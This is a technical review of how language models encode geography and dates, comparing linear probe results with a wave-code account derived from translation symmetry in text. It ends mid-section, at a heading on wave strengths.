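# Geographic and spatial representations in language models and the symmetries of space

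## What it means for a language model to reflect the symmetries of space

Large language models learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The models discussed here are trained only on text, without maps. Yet when such a model processes a city's name, the numbers it computes contain enough information to locate the city on the globe fairly accurately. Similarly, the numbers it computes for people and events can be used to estimate their dates.

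Researchers disagree about what this structure is. Some think the model stores coordinates, similar to latitude and longitude, along fixed directions. Others think the structure consists of wave-like patterns, which arise because text describes every stretch of space and time in roughly the same way. Sceptics suspect that the model has only learned which places belong together (Lyon with France, France with Europe), and that these associations resemble a map only after someone fits one to them.

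The dispute is about what "symmetry" means. A symmetry is a change that leaves some property the same. For example, sliding or turning a paper map on a table doesn't change the distances between its towns. We need some vocabulary to ask precisely whether anything inside a language model behaves in a matching way.

### Activations, embeddings and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers (a vector) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this vector, which is called the residual stream. The vector's value for one token at one layer is called an activation. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the Llama-2 models and kept the activation at the last token of each name. The activation for "Los Angeles" has 4,096 numbers in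 the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. The way an activation represents a piece of information, such as the city's longitude, is called the encoding of that information.

A static embedding is simpler. It is one fixed vector per word, so "Paris" gets the same numbers in a sentence about France as in one about Texas, whereas an activation can differ between the two. Static embeddings matter because their geometry follows almost directly from counts of words, and this makes them open to proof. The relevant count is co-occurrence: how often two words appear near each other, compared with chance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, count pairs of words up to sixteen words apart, with nearer pairs weighing more. If P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of two words and P(i,j) is the frequency of the pair,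 their measure is

M(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)).

It runs from −2 to 2 and is close to the logarithm of P(i,j)/P(i)P(j). Suppose "Lyon" and "Grenoble" turn up together three times as often as chance would have it. Then M is 2(3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1, and for two cities that meet only by chance it is 0. Static embeddings of the word2vec type, named after a widely used algorithm, approximate this table of numbers by inner products. (The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results; cosine similarity is the same thing after scaling both vectors to length one.)

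Thousands of numbers per city are hard to visualize, so researchers often reduce them to principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For American cities, one component might run from Boston at one end to San Diego at the other. This component isn't necessarily the first. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the leading components in Llama-2 mostly separated types of place.

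A linear probe is a formula w·h + b, where h is the activation, and the weights w and the constant b are the same for every city. To fit a probe for latitude, researchers choose weights that make the squared errors small on cities whose latitude is known, usually with a penalty on large weights. They then test the formula on cities left out of the fitting. The usual score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. Guessing the average latitude for every city scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes on the largest Llama-2 model reached 0.91 on places around the world. A high score shows that the information can be extracted from the activations but, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out, not that the model uses it.

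### Shifts and turns, rulers and compasses

Shifts of a flat map can be combined (10 km east, then 5 km north) and undone (10 km back west), and doing nothing counts as a shift of zero. A collection of transformations with these properties is a group, provided that how a sequence of them is bracketed makes no difference. Turns about a fixed centre also form a group. Shifts, turns and mirror reflections together make up the Euclidean group of the plane, the set of all transformations that preserve distance. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) uses it as a standard example. The order of transformations can matter in this larger group. Shifting a town from the centre of the map 10 km east and then giving the map a quarter turn anticlockwise about its centre puts the town 10 km north of the centre, whereas turning first and then shifting puts it 10 km east.

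A group can be used to study vectors once each of its transformations has a matrix. A rotation by the angle θ has the matrix R(θ), with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Multiplying R(30°) by R(60°) gives R(90°), just as rotating by 30° and 60° amounts to rotating by 90°. Assigning an invertible matrix to each transformation gives a linear representation of the group if multiplying the matrices always matches combining the transformations in this way. This report uses "representation" only in this sense. Multiplying by a matrix leaves the origin fixed, but a shift of the map moves it, so on the map itself a shift is an affine transformation, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a vector.

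The distance between two towns on the paper map, measured with a ruler, is the same after any shift or turn of the sheet, so it is invariant under both. The compass bearing from one town to the other also stays the same when the sheet slides, but turning the sheet clockwise by 30° adds 30° to the bearing, whichever two towns one picks. This is equivariance, which means that the measurement changes by a fixed rule that depends only on the transformation. In symbols, f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g, and equivariant if f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ(g) is the matching transformation of the outputs. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins et al., 2018) applied the second definition to states of the world and the internal states of a learning system, and this is the sense of equivariance needed for activations.

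### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who writes that a language model reflects the symmetries of space may mean any of the following.

1. The statistics of text are unchanged when every place is shifted, or turned, by the same amount.
2. The similarity between the activations of two places depends only on their separation.
3. For each shift or turn, one fixed linear or affine map on activations carries every place to its shifted or turned counterpart.
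4. The model applies such a map when it computes.

Claim 1 is only about the training text. Karkada and colleagues assume that P(i,j) equals P(i)P(j) times a function of the distance between i and j. This function, or the matching one for M, is the kernel. The names of two towns 100 km apart in Kansas should then appear together more often than chance by the same factor as those of two towns 100 km apart in Bavaria. Symmetry under shifts alone would allow the factor to depend on direction as well, so east–west neighbours could differ from north–south ones. A kernel that depends only on distance is also symmetric under rotations and reflections.

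Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, give the general form of the symmetry, M(gx, gy) = M(x, y) for every transformation g in the group. Months fit it neatly, because a shift by one month carries each month onto the next and December onto January. Cities fit it less neatly, because shifting France 200 km east would put Paris near Bar-le-Duc, a small town that writers mention far less often. Dividing by P(i)P(j) is meant to cancel that difference in frequency, but most points on a shifted map have no name, so for places the symmetry is a property of the kernel. Maps of a region also have edges, unlike the cycle of months.

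Claim 2 is about the model. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) hypothesise a version of it for colours, years and dates, in which the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby values is a function of the distance between those values. For idealised static embeddings, the claim follows from the symmetry of the text. If the vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, their inner products equal the entries of M, so they depend on whatever M depends on. No such theorem covers the activations of a full language model, where the evidence for the step from text to geometry comes from measurement.

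Claim 3 requires equivariance, which is a stronger condition than a good readout. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a state with two parts, u and v, of which a network keeps only u. A probe can read u perfectly, but no operation on what the network kept can produce the result of swapping u and v. Similarly, if a model encoded only latitude, a latitude probe would score 1, but no operation on the encoding could rotate the map by a quarter turn, because the new latitude depends on the lost longitude.

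Sun's general condition is that if the network represents two states identically, it must also represent them identically after the transformation. An encoding that recorded only a city's country would fail this condition near borders. It gives Nantes and Strasbourg the same vector, but a shift of 200 km east leaves Nantes in France and moves Strasbourg deep into Germany, so no single function of that vector can give the right result for both. A linear probe could still do well on such an encoding by placing every city at the centre of its country, as Gurnee and Tegmark describe.

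The second and third claims are related, because equivariance follows if the inner products between activations stay exactly the same when all places shift together. Two families of vectors with the same inner products have the same shape, so some rotation of activation space, perhaps with a reflection, carries one family onto the other. That rotation is the fixed map that equivariance requires. Equivariance does not guarantee unchanged inner products, because a fixed map can carry each place's activation exactly to that of its shifted counterpart while stretching activation space in one direction and squeezing it in another.

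Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify quantities by which changes of description preserve them. An arbitrary invertible affine change of the activations, h′ = Ah + c, preserves straight lines but not lengths or angles. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles, and rotations and reflections also preserve distances. Adding the same vector c to every activation changes the cosines between them unless one first subtracts the average activation. A claim that similarity depends on separation must therefore specify the measure of similarity and whether the activations were centred. If each shift corresponds to a fixed affine map of the activations, that remains true under any of these changes.

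Claim 4 is about what happens when the model runs, and evidence for the other three claims does not settle it. The clearest example is the calendar. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations for days and months in Mistral and Llama form circles in their top two principal components. Moving forward some number of months would then correspond to rotating the circle, and a model could answer "what month is six months after August?" by rotating it 180°.

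Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the circle at the month's token. The model combines the two inputs at the end of the question in layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25. They then copied the relevant part of the activation from the month question into a plain addition prompt. In over 60% of trials the model output the ordinary sum (6 + 8 = 14 for the August question) or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. Llama adds the numbers first and then converts 14 into February.

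Geometric scores can also mislead in the other direction. In vision models, Sun found that a random operator could score better than a correctly fitted one on a geometric measure of how closely it matched a true hue rotation, even though it severely disrupted the network's later computation.

### Coordinates and waves

It is tempting to treat stored coordinates and symmetry as rival explanations. The algebra shows that they are not opposites. Let x be a position on a flat map, written as kilometres east and north of some origin, and suppose the activation of a place is

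h(x) = a + Bx,

where a is a fixed vector and B is a matrix with two columns, one direction in activation space for east and one for north. This is the coordinate code. Shift the place by t and the activation becomes a + Bx + Bt, which is the old activation plus the fixed vector Bt. The added vector is the same for Lisbon as for Warsaw.

Turning the map about its origin by R changes the activation to a + BRx. If the two columns of B are not parallel, a matrix B⁺ recovers x from h − a, so the turned activation is a + BRB⁺(h − a). The matrix BRB⁺ acts only within the map plane, which is the plane the two columns span. A model with this code would satisfy claim 3 exactly for every shift and every turn, using two dimensions.

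A shift in position can move an activation in a different direction from the one a probe reads. Suppose a place e km east and n km north has the activation (e + n, n). A shift east adds a multiple of (1, 0), while the probe that recovers e has weights (1, −1), at 45° to that direction. Yao and colleagues note more generally that displacements and probes follow different transformation rules, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. Adding a probe's weights to an activation to move a city east therefore relies on a further assumption about the geometry.

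The wave code works differently. Along one dimension it consists of pairs

(r cos kx, r sin kx),

with a different wavenumber k and strength r for each pair; on a map, kx becomes an inner product and each wave has a direction as well as a length. Karkada and colleagues derive this form for static embeddings from translation-symmetric text. The addition formulas for sine and cosine show what a shift by t does: it multiplies the pair by the matrix R(kt), turning it through the angle kt. With a wavelength of 4,000 km, a shift of 1,000 km along the wave turns the pair by 90° wherever the place lies, and a pair with half that wavelength turns by 180°. For the months, the slowest pair should turn by 30° per month and the next by 60°. Storan and colleagues measured medians of 31° and 66° in embeddings built from a small Wikipedia corpus.

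A shift is an added vector in the coordinate code and a set of rotations in the wave code, so both codes have a fixed map for it. The two codes give different similarities between activations, but in both, the squared distance between the activations for places x and y depends only on the displacement x − y. In the coordinate code, it is the squared length of B(x − y), which depends only on the distance between the places if the activation directions for east and north are perpendicular and equally long. In the wave code, each sine and cosine pair contributes 2r²(1 − cos k(x − y)) to the squared distance.

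Inner products, unlike distances, depend on absolute position in the coordinate code but not in the wave code. For waves, the inner product is the sum of the terms r² cos k(x − y), which depend only on the displacement between places. For coordinates in one dimension with a = 0 and B = 1, places at 0 and 1 km have an inner product of 0, while places at 100 and 101 km have one of 10,100, although each pair is 1 km apart. Centring the activations doesn't remove this dependence, because it only moves the origin to the middle of the data. Claim 2 therefore holds for both codes under shifts if similarity means distance, but only for the wave code if it means inner product. Over short ranges, distances in the two codes behave alike, because each wave contributes 2r²(1 − cos kd) to the squared distance, which is close to r²k²d² when the displacement d is small compared with the wavelength. At long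 range, distances between coordinates keep growing, while those between waves level off or fall.

Rotations reverse the advantage. When a map is rotated by 45°, a wave that ran from west to east runs diagonally. If the code contains no diagonal wave of that length, no fixed matrix can build one exactly from the waves it has. A code with waves of equal length along the east–west and north–south axes can handle only rotations by multiples of 90°, and handling every rotation would require waves in all directions. Sun proves more generally that, for encodings made of harmonics, a fixed linear map exists exactly when the transformation carries the retained harmonics into one another. Rotations are easier to handle on a sphere, because its counterparts of waves, the spherical harmonics, come in finite sets that every rotation preserves.

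A linear probe can read coordinates from either code. It reads them directly from the coordinate code, and it can recover them from waves because a weighted sum of sines can approximate a straight line. If a one-dimensional map spans the full wavelength of its slowest wave, the Fourier series of a straight line gives a best possible R² of 0.61 from the slowest pair alone, 0.89 from the first five pairs and 0.94 from ten. If the map spans only half that wavelength, the slowest sine alone reaches almost 0.99, since half a period of a sine wave is nearly straight. Karkada and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, with the error falling more slowly on a two-dimensional map than on a timeline. Either stored coordinates with some noise or a modest number of clean waves could therefore produce a score of 0.91 for latitude and longitude.

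Which code a model has is an empirical question. It may have the coordinate code, the wave code, a mixture of the two, or regional labels that approximate either one without a fixed map for any shift. Whichever it has, the text it learned from is only roughly symmetric, so experiments also need to measure how well the fixed maps hold and over what distances. Whether a model uses its spatial geometry needs a separate test, because Llama clearly represents the months in a circle but does not rotate that circle to add months.

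## The view that models store coordinates along linear directions

On the simplest account, a language model stores a place's location as two numbers, each a position along a direction in activation space, and stores dates along a separate direction. Most of the support for this account comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who tested whether language models contain a literal world model by trying to extract a map of the world from one. Their paper came out in 2023 and appeared at a conference in 2024, and many later studies reuse its data or method.

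### Six lists of names and one formula

Three of their six datasets concern space. The world dataset has 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, from a database built on Wikipedia, limited to places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The second has 29,997 places in the contiguous United States, including counties, zip codes and colleges, and the third has 19,838 schools, churches, bridges and other sites in New York City. The other three datasets concern time: 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

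Gurnee and Tegmark took steps to keep probes from scoring well through shortcuts. They kept all buildings of a New York complex together, in either the fitting data or the test data, so a probe couldn't locate a university library from being fitted on the same university's dormitories. They also kept all works by one creator together. About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County", because they read the activation at the last token and didn't want that token to be the name of a state.

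They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and saved the activation at every layer. For n names, the activations from one layer form a matrix A with n rows. The true values form a matrix Y, with two columns for latitude and longitude or one for a date. The probe is the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

and the solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression. The penalty λ keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the names it has seen. To choose λ, they checked how well each name in the fitting data could be predicted from the rest.

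### How accurate the probes are

The scores below are R² on names left out of the fitting, at a layer 60% of the way through each model. The last column is for a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, on the largest model.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
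| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.911 still leaves a typical error of √0.089, or about 0.3 standard deviations. If the latitudes in a list had a standard deviation of 20°, the typical error would be 6°, or some 660 km. A world map drawn with errors of that size would be recognisable, but the errors would be too large to tell Lyon from Paris.

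Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia, an older family of models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which did much worse than Llama-2. They suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2.

The nonlinear probe tests whether the encoding is linear. If a model stored latitude in a form that a weighted sum could only approximate, a more flexible formula should predict it more accurately. The largest gain from the nonlinear probe for any model and dataset was 0.02, and outside the world list it lowered the score more often than it raised it. Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that models encode space and time linearly, "or at the very least" in a linearly decodable way. The weaker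 claim is safer because a linear probe can also recover position from a wave code. However, *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes were clearly more accurate in models trained on local descriptions of places.

The wording around a name affected the scores less than one might expect. Asking Llama-2 for a place's latitude and longitude hardly changed them, and neither did a hint that the place was in the United States or New York. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected, and writing names in capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, adding a full stop and reading the activation there raised the score. They reason that it is useful for a model to retrieve a place's location whenever the name comes up, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, because the text that follows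 may depend on it.

The evidence is weakest for New York. Because the largest model had its biggest relative lead there, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of single cities. Garg (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *How High Is 0.6?*. He re-ran the New York probe on the 7-billion-parameter model and got 0.218, compared with 0.219 in the original paper. He then predicted the same coordinates without a language model, using only counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name, and got 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37). That score is higher than the smallest Llama-2's and statistically indistinguishable from the largest's, probably because many of the names contain boroughs and numbers.

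The results on the other datasets are more convincing. Predictions from spelling alone scored 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places, which is high, but the probes on the smallest and largest Llama-2 models still explained 63% to 77% of what spelling left unexplained. For songs, films and books, predictions from spelling scored only 0.16, compared with 0.885 for the largest model, so this is the most convincing of the three results on time.

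### Why the results looked like a map and a timeline

A probe puts every name on one scale, in degrees or in years, even if the model itself doesn't. The model might encode the latitudes of cities along one direction and those of lakes along another, and a single probe could add the two together. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one kind of entity at a time, such as all natural landmarks, and measuring how well a probe fitted on the other kinds predicted the values for the one left out.

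The test used a measure called proximity error, which is the share of entities whose predicted positions lie closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This measure treats a 500 km miss as worse on the crowded east coast of the United States than in Siberia. In the largest model, leaving out the kind of entity being tested raised the error from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and from 0.173 to 0.203 for US places, so one formula largely works for cities, lakes and buildings. For historical figures of different occupations, the error stayed at 0.149. It rose most for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. Their predicted order still stayed close to the true one, which suggests that the probe shifted the dates of a whole category.

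Their other argument is that the information is prominent in the activations. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a great deal, so they also fitted probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights, using only the largest principal components of the activations. The spatial and temporal information appeared within about the first dozen components, soon after those that separate kinds of entity. As they added components, the rank order of the predictions became accurate much sooner than the values did. They take this to mean that the model has its own coordinates, and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert them into degrees and years.

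That reading fits the coordinate view, but the gap between order and value could also have another cause. Suppose activations for places from south to north lie along a gently bent curve. Projecting them onto one direction preserves their order but compresses the distances near the ends, and straightening the curve requires further directions. The result is the same gap that a straight line in unfamiliar units would produce.

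Gurnee and Tegmark claimed less about world models than their paper's reception might suggest. They concluded that Llama-2 has "basic ingredients of a world model", but wrote that a map and a timeline don't amount to a dynamic causal model, which could predict what follows from what. They conjectured that such a model exists but said they hadn't shown it. They also acknowledged that a probe might assemble coordinates out of simpler features. Their probes did worse on countries left out of the fitting entirely, though still better than chance. They argued separately that the model uses the information, citing individual "space neurons" and "time neurons" as evidence.

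### Replications and newer models

The accuracy figures are not seriously disputed. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reproduced the Llama-2 results for world places and historical figures, but his aim was to show how much of that accuracy static embeddings can match. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, review the work published between the original results and his reproduction. Godey and colleagues found the same kind of readout in a wide range of smaller models, and accuracy rose with the amount of geographic information in the training text.

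De Sabbata and colleagues used a method from spatial statistics instead of predicting coordinates. They gave Mistral-7B, an open model, the names of 6,294 populated places in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in four north-eastern US states. For each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, they tested whether nearby places tend to have similar values. They used Moran's I, which is roughly the correlation between a place's value and the average over its neighbours. They rejected the hypothesis that neighbours are unrelated. They also found spatial patterns in the components extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a method that splits activations into many parts, few of them active at once.

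This is weaker support for stored coordinates than it may seem. Neighbouring places can have similar activations even if the model doesn't encode their coordinates along a straight axis. Each prompt also gave the country, province or state after the place name, and De Sabbata and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of the prompt. Two towns in the same Italian province therefore shared part of their prompt, so some of the similarity was already in the input, as the researchers partly anticipated.

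Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used linear probes to recover dates from newer models, including members of the Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and OLMo families, in five languages. The probes recovered days, months and years better in some models than in others. In English, the models where the probes worked better also correctly answered more questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, with a correlation of 0.77 across models. In Hausa, which has far less training text, the correlation was 0.10. Dates written in the prompt are easier to recover than release years, though, because the year is already in the input and the model doesn't have to recall it from training.

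Newer models still show little evidence of a city-scale map without further training. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B coordinates in Los Angeles and London and compared the models' descriptions with text from Airbnb listings. Gemma scored only slightly above a baseline that picked descriptions at random, and the other two scored below it, though the random descriptions had the advantage of being written in the right style.

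Chu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on such descriptions. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were best at recalling locations they had seen. Models that received a continuous encoding of position, 144 numbers projected into the model's input, did better than those with text coordinates in parts of the city withheld from training, and probes at successive layers gave results consistent with a more spatially organised encoding. These results show that language models can use a smooth spatial code when given one, but not whether they develop one by predicting text.

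### The same step north everywhere

Besides accurate probes, the coordinate view predicts that the same shift in position adds the same vector to the activation of any place, and that a shift twice as far adds a vector twice as long. For example, Porto is about 270 km north and slightly east of Lisbon, and Knoxville is about 250 km north and slightly east of Atlanta. The activation for Porto minus that for Lisbon should be close to the activation for Knoxville minus that for Atlanta, after averaging over enough such pairs to cancel the other differences between the cities.

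Ruder (2023), in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, argued that the map in Llama-2 was not very surprising and cited a well-known earlier example from word2vec, in which the vector for Paris, minus France, plus Italy, is closest to the vector for Rome. In that example, the same vector leads from a country to its capital. The geographic version of this idea also requires the vector to scale with distance.

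A linear direction for north is easier to test than one for east, because a degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, while a degree of longitude shrinks from 111 km at the equator to about 56 km at 60° north. If a representation is linear in degrees of longitude, moving 100 km east therefore changes it by different amounts at different latitudes.

No one appears to have published a direct test of this prediction on place names. High probe scores are no substitute for one, because an accurate probe shows only that a step north changes the activation by the right amount along the probe's weight vector. It doesn't measure how the activation changes in the thousands of other directions.

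A linear probe can recover a model's coordinates perfectly even if the model has no fixed vector for north. Gurnee and Tegmark's own conjecture about the structure illustrates this. They suspect a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which the model combines the vectors of the nearest anchor points at each of several scales. Take a single scale, with anchors 0, 1,000 and 2,000 km north of some origin, represented by perpendicular unit vectors. A place halfway between the first two anchors has the activation (0.5, 0.5, 0), and one halfway between the last two has (0, 0.5, 0.5). A probe with weights (0, 1000, 2000) recovers every position exactly, so its R² is 1. But moving 100 km north adds (−0.1, 0.1, 0) to the southern place's activation and (0, −0.1, 0.1) to the northern one's, and these two vectors point 120° apart.

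*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on the question. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as latitude. Modell's method instead searches for the functions of position that a linear formula can best recover from the activations, each uncorrelated with the ones before. If the activations contained only coordinates and information unrelated to location, the search would find only two functions, both weighted sums of latitude and longitude.

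He applied it to 17,381 places from the US dataset in Llama-2-7B and found many more. Three functions were much more predictable than the rest, and the best of them was more predictable than latitude or longitude. When he rotated the top 32 functions to make them easier to interpret, many picked out single states. For songs, films and books, the most predictable function was nearly the release date itself, but others separated the decades. The average activation therefore traces a curved sheet as one moves across the United States, and a step north can't add exactly the same vector everywhere. A weaker version of the view is still consistent with these results, in which one part of the activation holds flat coordinates and other parts hold information such as states and regions. Only the part with flat coordinates would then have to obey the prediction.

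Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, offer some support for the weaker version. They studied commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They took just two pairs of places at opposite extremes and added up the differences between their vectors to build an axis. They then scored other famous places by the cosine of their vectors with that axis. In a Google model, the scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94. A direction taken from four places can order much of the world without any fitting, as one would expect if north and east had their own directions. But this method, too, measures movement only along a single axis.

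Their results for time, by contrast, are evidence against a single linear direction. With daily averages of newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025, axes built from nearby dates ordered the days better than one axis for the whole period, and an axis built from one period did not work for dates outside it. If each day added the same vector, the axis for the whole period should have worked at least as well as those built from nearby dates. But news embeddings vary with the topics of the day, so the failure may be specific to news.

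Bhatia and colleagues came close to a direct test for dates. They define the step from each year to the next as the difference between the two years' average activations, and note that a stable "forward-in-time" direction exists if most steps point the same way. But their main analysis relies on the R² of probes, which can be high whether or not the steps are parallel.

The same measurement on place names would distinguish the candidates fairly well. One would take many pairs of places with the same displacement in different parts of the world, average the difference vectors within each area, and compare the averages between areas. If the model stores coordinates, the averages are parallel and equally long. If the code is a single wave, the difference vectors turn steadily along the wave. If the model holds only regional labels, the difference vectors are near zero within a region and large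 across its borders, in directions that depend on which two regions meet there.

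## The view that spatial geometry comes from translation symmetry in text

The main alternative to the view that models store coordinates is that spatial geometry comes from the statistics of the training text. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the co-occurrence of two places depends only on the distance between them, word embeddings learned from the text vary in waves across the map. On this account, a probe recovers latitude and longitude by adding up these waves, without the model storing either number.

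The proof starts with a result from an earlier paper, which shows how to calculate every word's embedding from counts of word pairs. It then uses the symmetry to work out what those embeddings look like.

### From word counts to vectors

Word2vec learns one vector per word from a text. It raises the inner product of two words' vectors when the words appear near each other, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that if the vectors had enough entries, the inner products would settle at log(P(i,j)/P(i)P(j)), the pointwise mutual information of the two words. Real embeddings are too small to match this value for every pair. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, but 200-entry vectors for those words contain only two million numbers. The embeddings can therefore reproduce only part of the table of pointwise mutual information, and what they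 learn depends on which part.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this question for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced the logarithms in the algorithm's objective with the first terms of their power series. If s is the inner product of two words' vectors, the pair then contributes

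a(s²/4 − s) + b(s²/4 + s)

to the quantity that training minimises. Here a is how often the pair occurs and b is how often it would occur by chance, each multiplied by a weight that the algorithm's designer can set. Completing the square turns this into

¼(a + b)(s − M)² + constant, where M = (a − b) / ½(a + b).

If the two weights are equal, M is the co-occurrence measure M(i,j) defined earlier. The matrix M\* contains these values for every pair of words. The designer can also choose the weights so that a + b is the same for every pair. All pairs then count equally, and training amounts to finding vectors whose inner products match M\* with the smallest total squared error.

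Linear algebra has a standard solution to this problem. An eigenvector of M\* is a list with one number per word that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it, so that every entry changes by the same factor, the eigenvalue λ. Take the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, assume that these eigenvalues are positive, and scale each eigenvector to length one. If v₁(i) is the entry of the first eigenvector for word i, the best d-dimensional embedding of that word is

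(√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i)),

up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues become prominent directions, and those beyond the d-th disappear.

The 2025 paper checked the approximation against ordinary word2vec on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec answered 68.0% of a standard set of word-analogy questions correctly, and the simplified algorithm answered 65.1%. Vectors calculated directly from the eigenvectors of M\* scored 66.3%. The same calculation on the table of logarithms scored only 8.4%, although the two tables are nearly equal for moderate values. For word pairs that rarely occur together, the logarithm approaches minus infinity while M stays above −2, so a least-squares fit to the logarithms uses most of its capacity on those pairs.

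### Four towns round a lake

Suppose four towns called North, East, South and West stand evenly spaced round a lake. The kernel, which gives M from the distance between two towns, has the value 1 for a town and itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for towns on opposite shores. Solving the formula for M shows what this means in a text. The name of a town turns up near another mention of itself 3 times as often as by chance, near the name of a neighbour 1.67 times as often, and near the name of the town opposite 1.22 times as often. The towns' part of M\* is

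| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| East | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| South | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| West | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, which is how translation symmetry shows up in a matrix. Multiplying out confirms that it has these eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector (North, East, South, West) | Cycles round the lake | Eigenvalue |
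|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 (cosine) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 (sine) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

For the embeddings, we scale each eigenvector to length one and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The constant eigenvector gives every town the same coordinate, 0.74, and centring removes it. Three coordinates remain:

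- North: (0.63, 0, 0.22)
- East: (0, 0.63, −0.22)
- South: (−0.63, 0, 0.22)
- West: (0, −0.63, −0.22)

The towns lie in the right order on a circle of radius √(0.8/2) = 0.63 in the first two coordinates. The third coordinate lifts North and South and lowers East and West, so the ring bends into a saddle. The twelve months form the same shape in three-dimensional plots, which Karkada and colleagues call "Calendar Pringles" after the saddle-shaped crisps.

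Moving every town one place round the lake sends North to East, East to South and so on. On the embeddings, this move is a quarter turn of the first two coordinates and a change of sign in the third:

(x, y, z) → (−y, x, −z).

The matrix of this map has rows (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1). Its square moves every town two places, and its fourth power is the identity, since four moves return each town to its starting place. The powers of the matrix are therefore a linear representation of the group of shifts around the lake. Reflections also have matrices. For example, the matrix that exchanges East and West and leaves North and South in place changes the sign of y.

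The embedding distorts the relative distances between the lake towns. Neighbouring towns are 1.00 apart in it and opposite towns 1.26, whereas the diagonal of a real square is 1.41 times its side. The difference comes from the third coordinate, which separates neighbouring towns but leaves opposite towns at the same height.

### Waves from the symmetry, their strengths from the kernel

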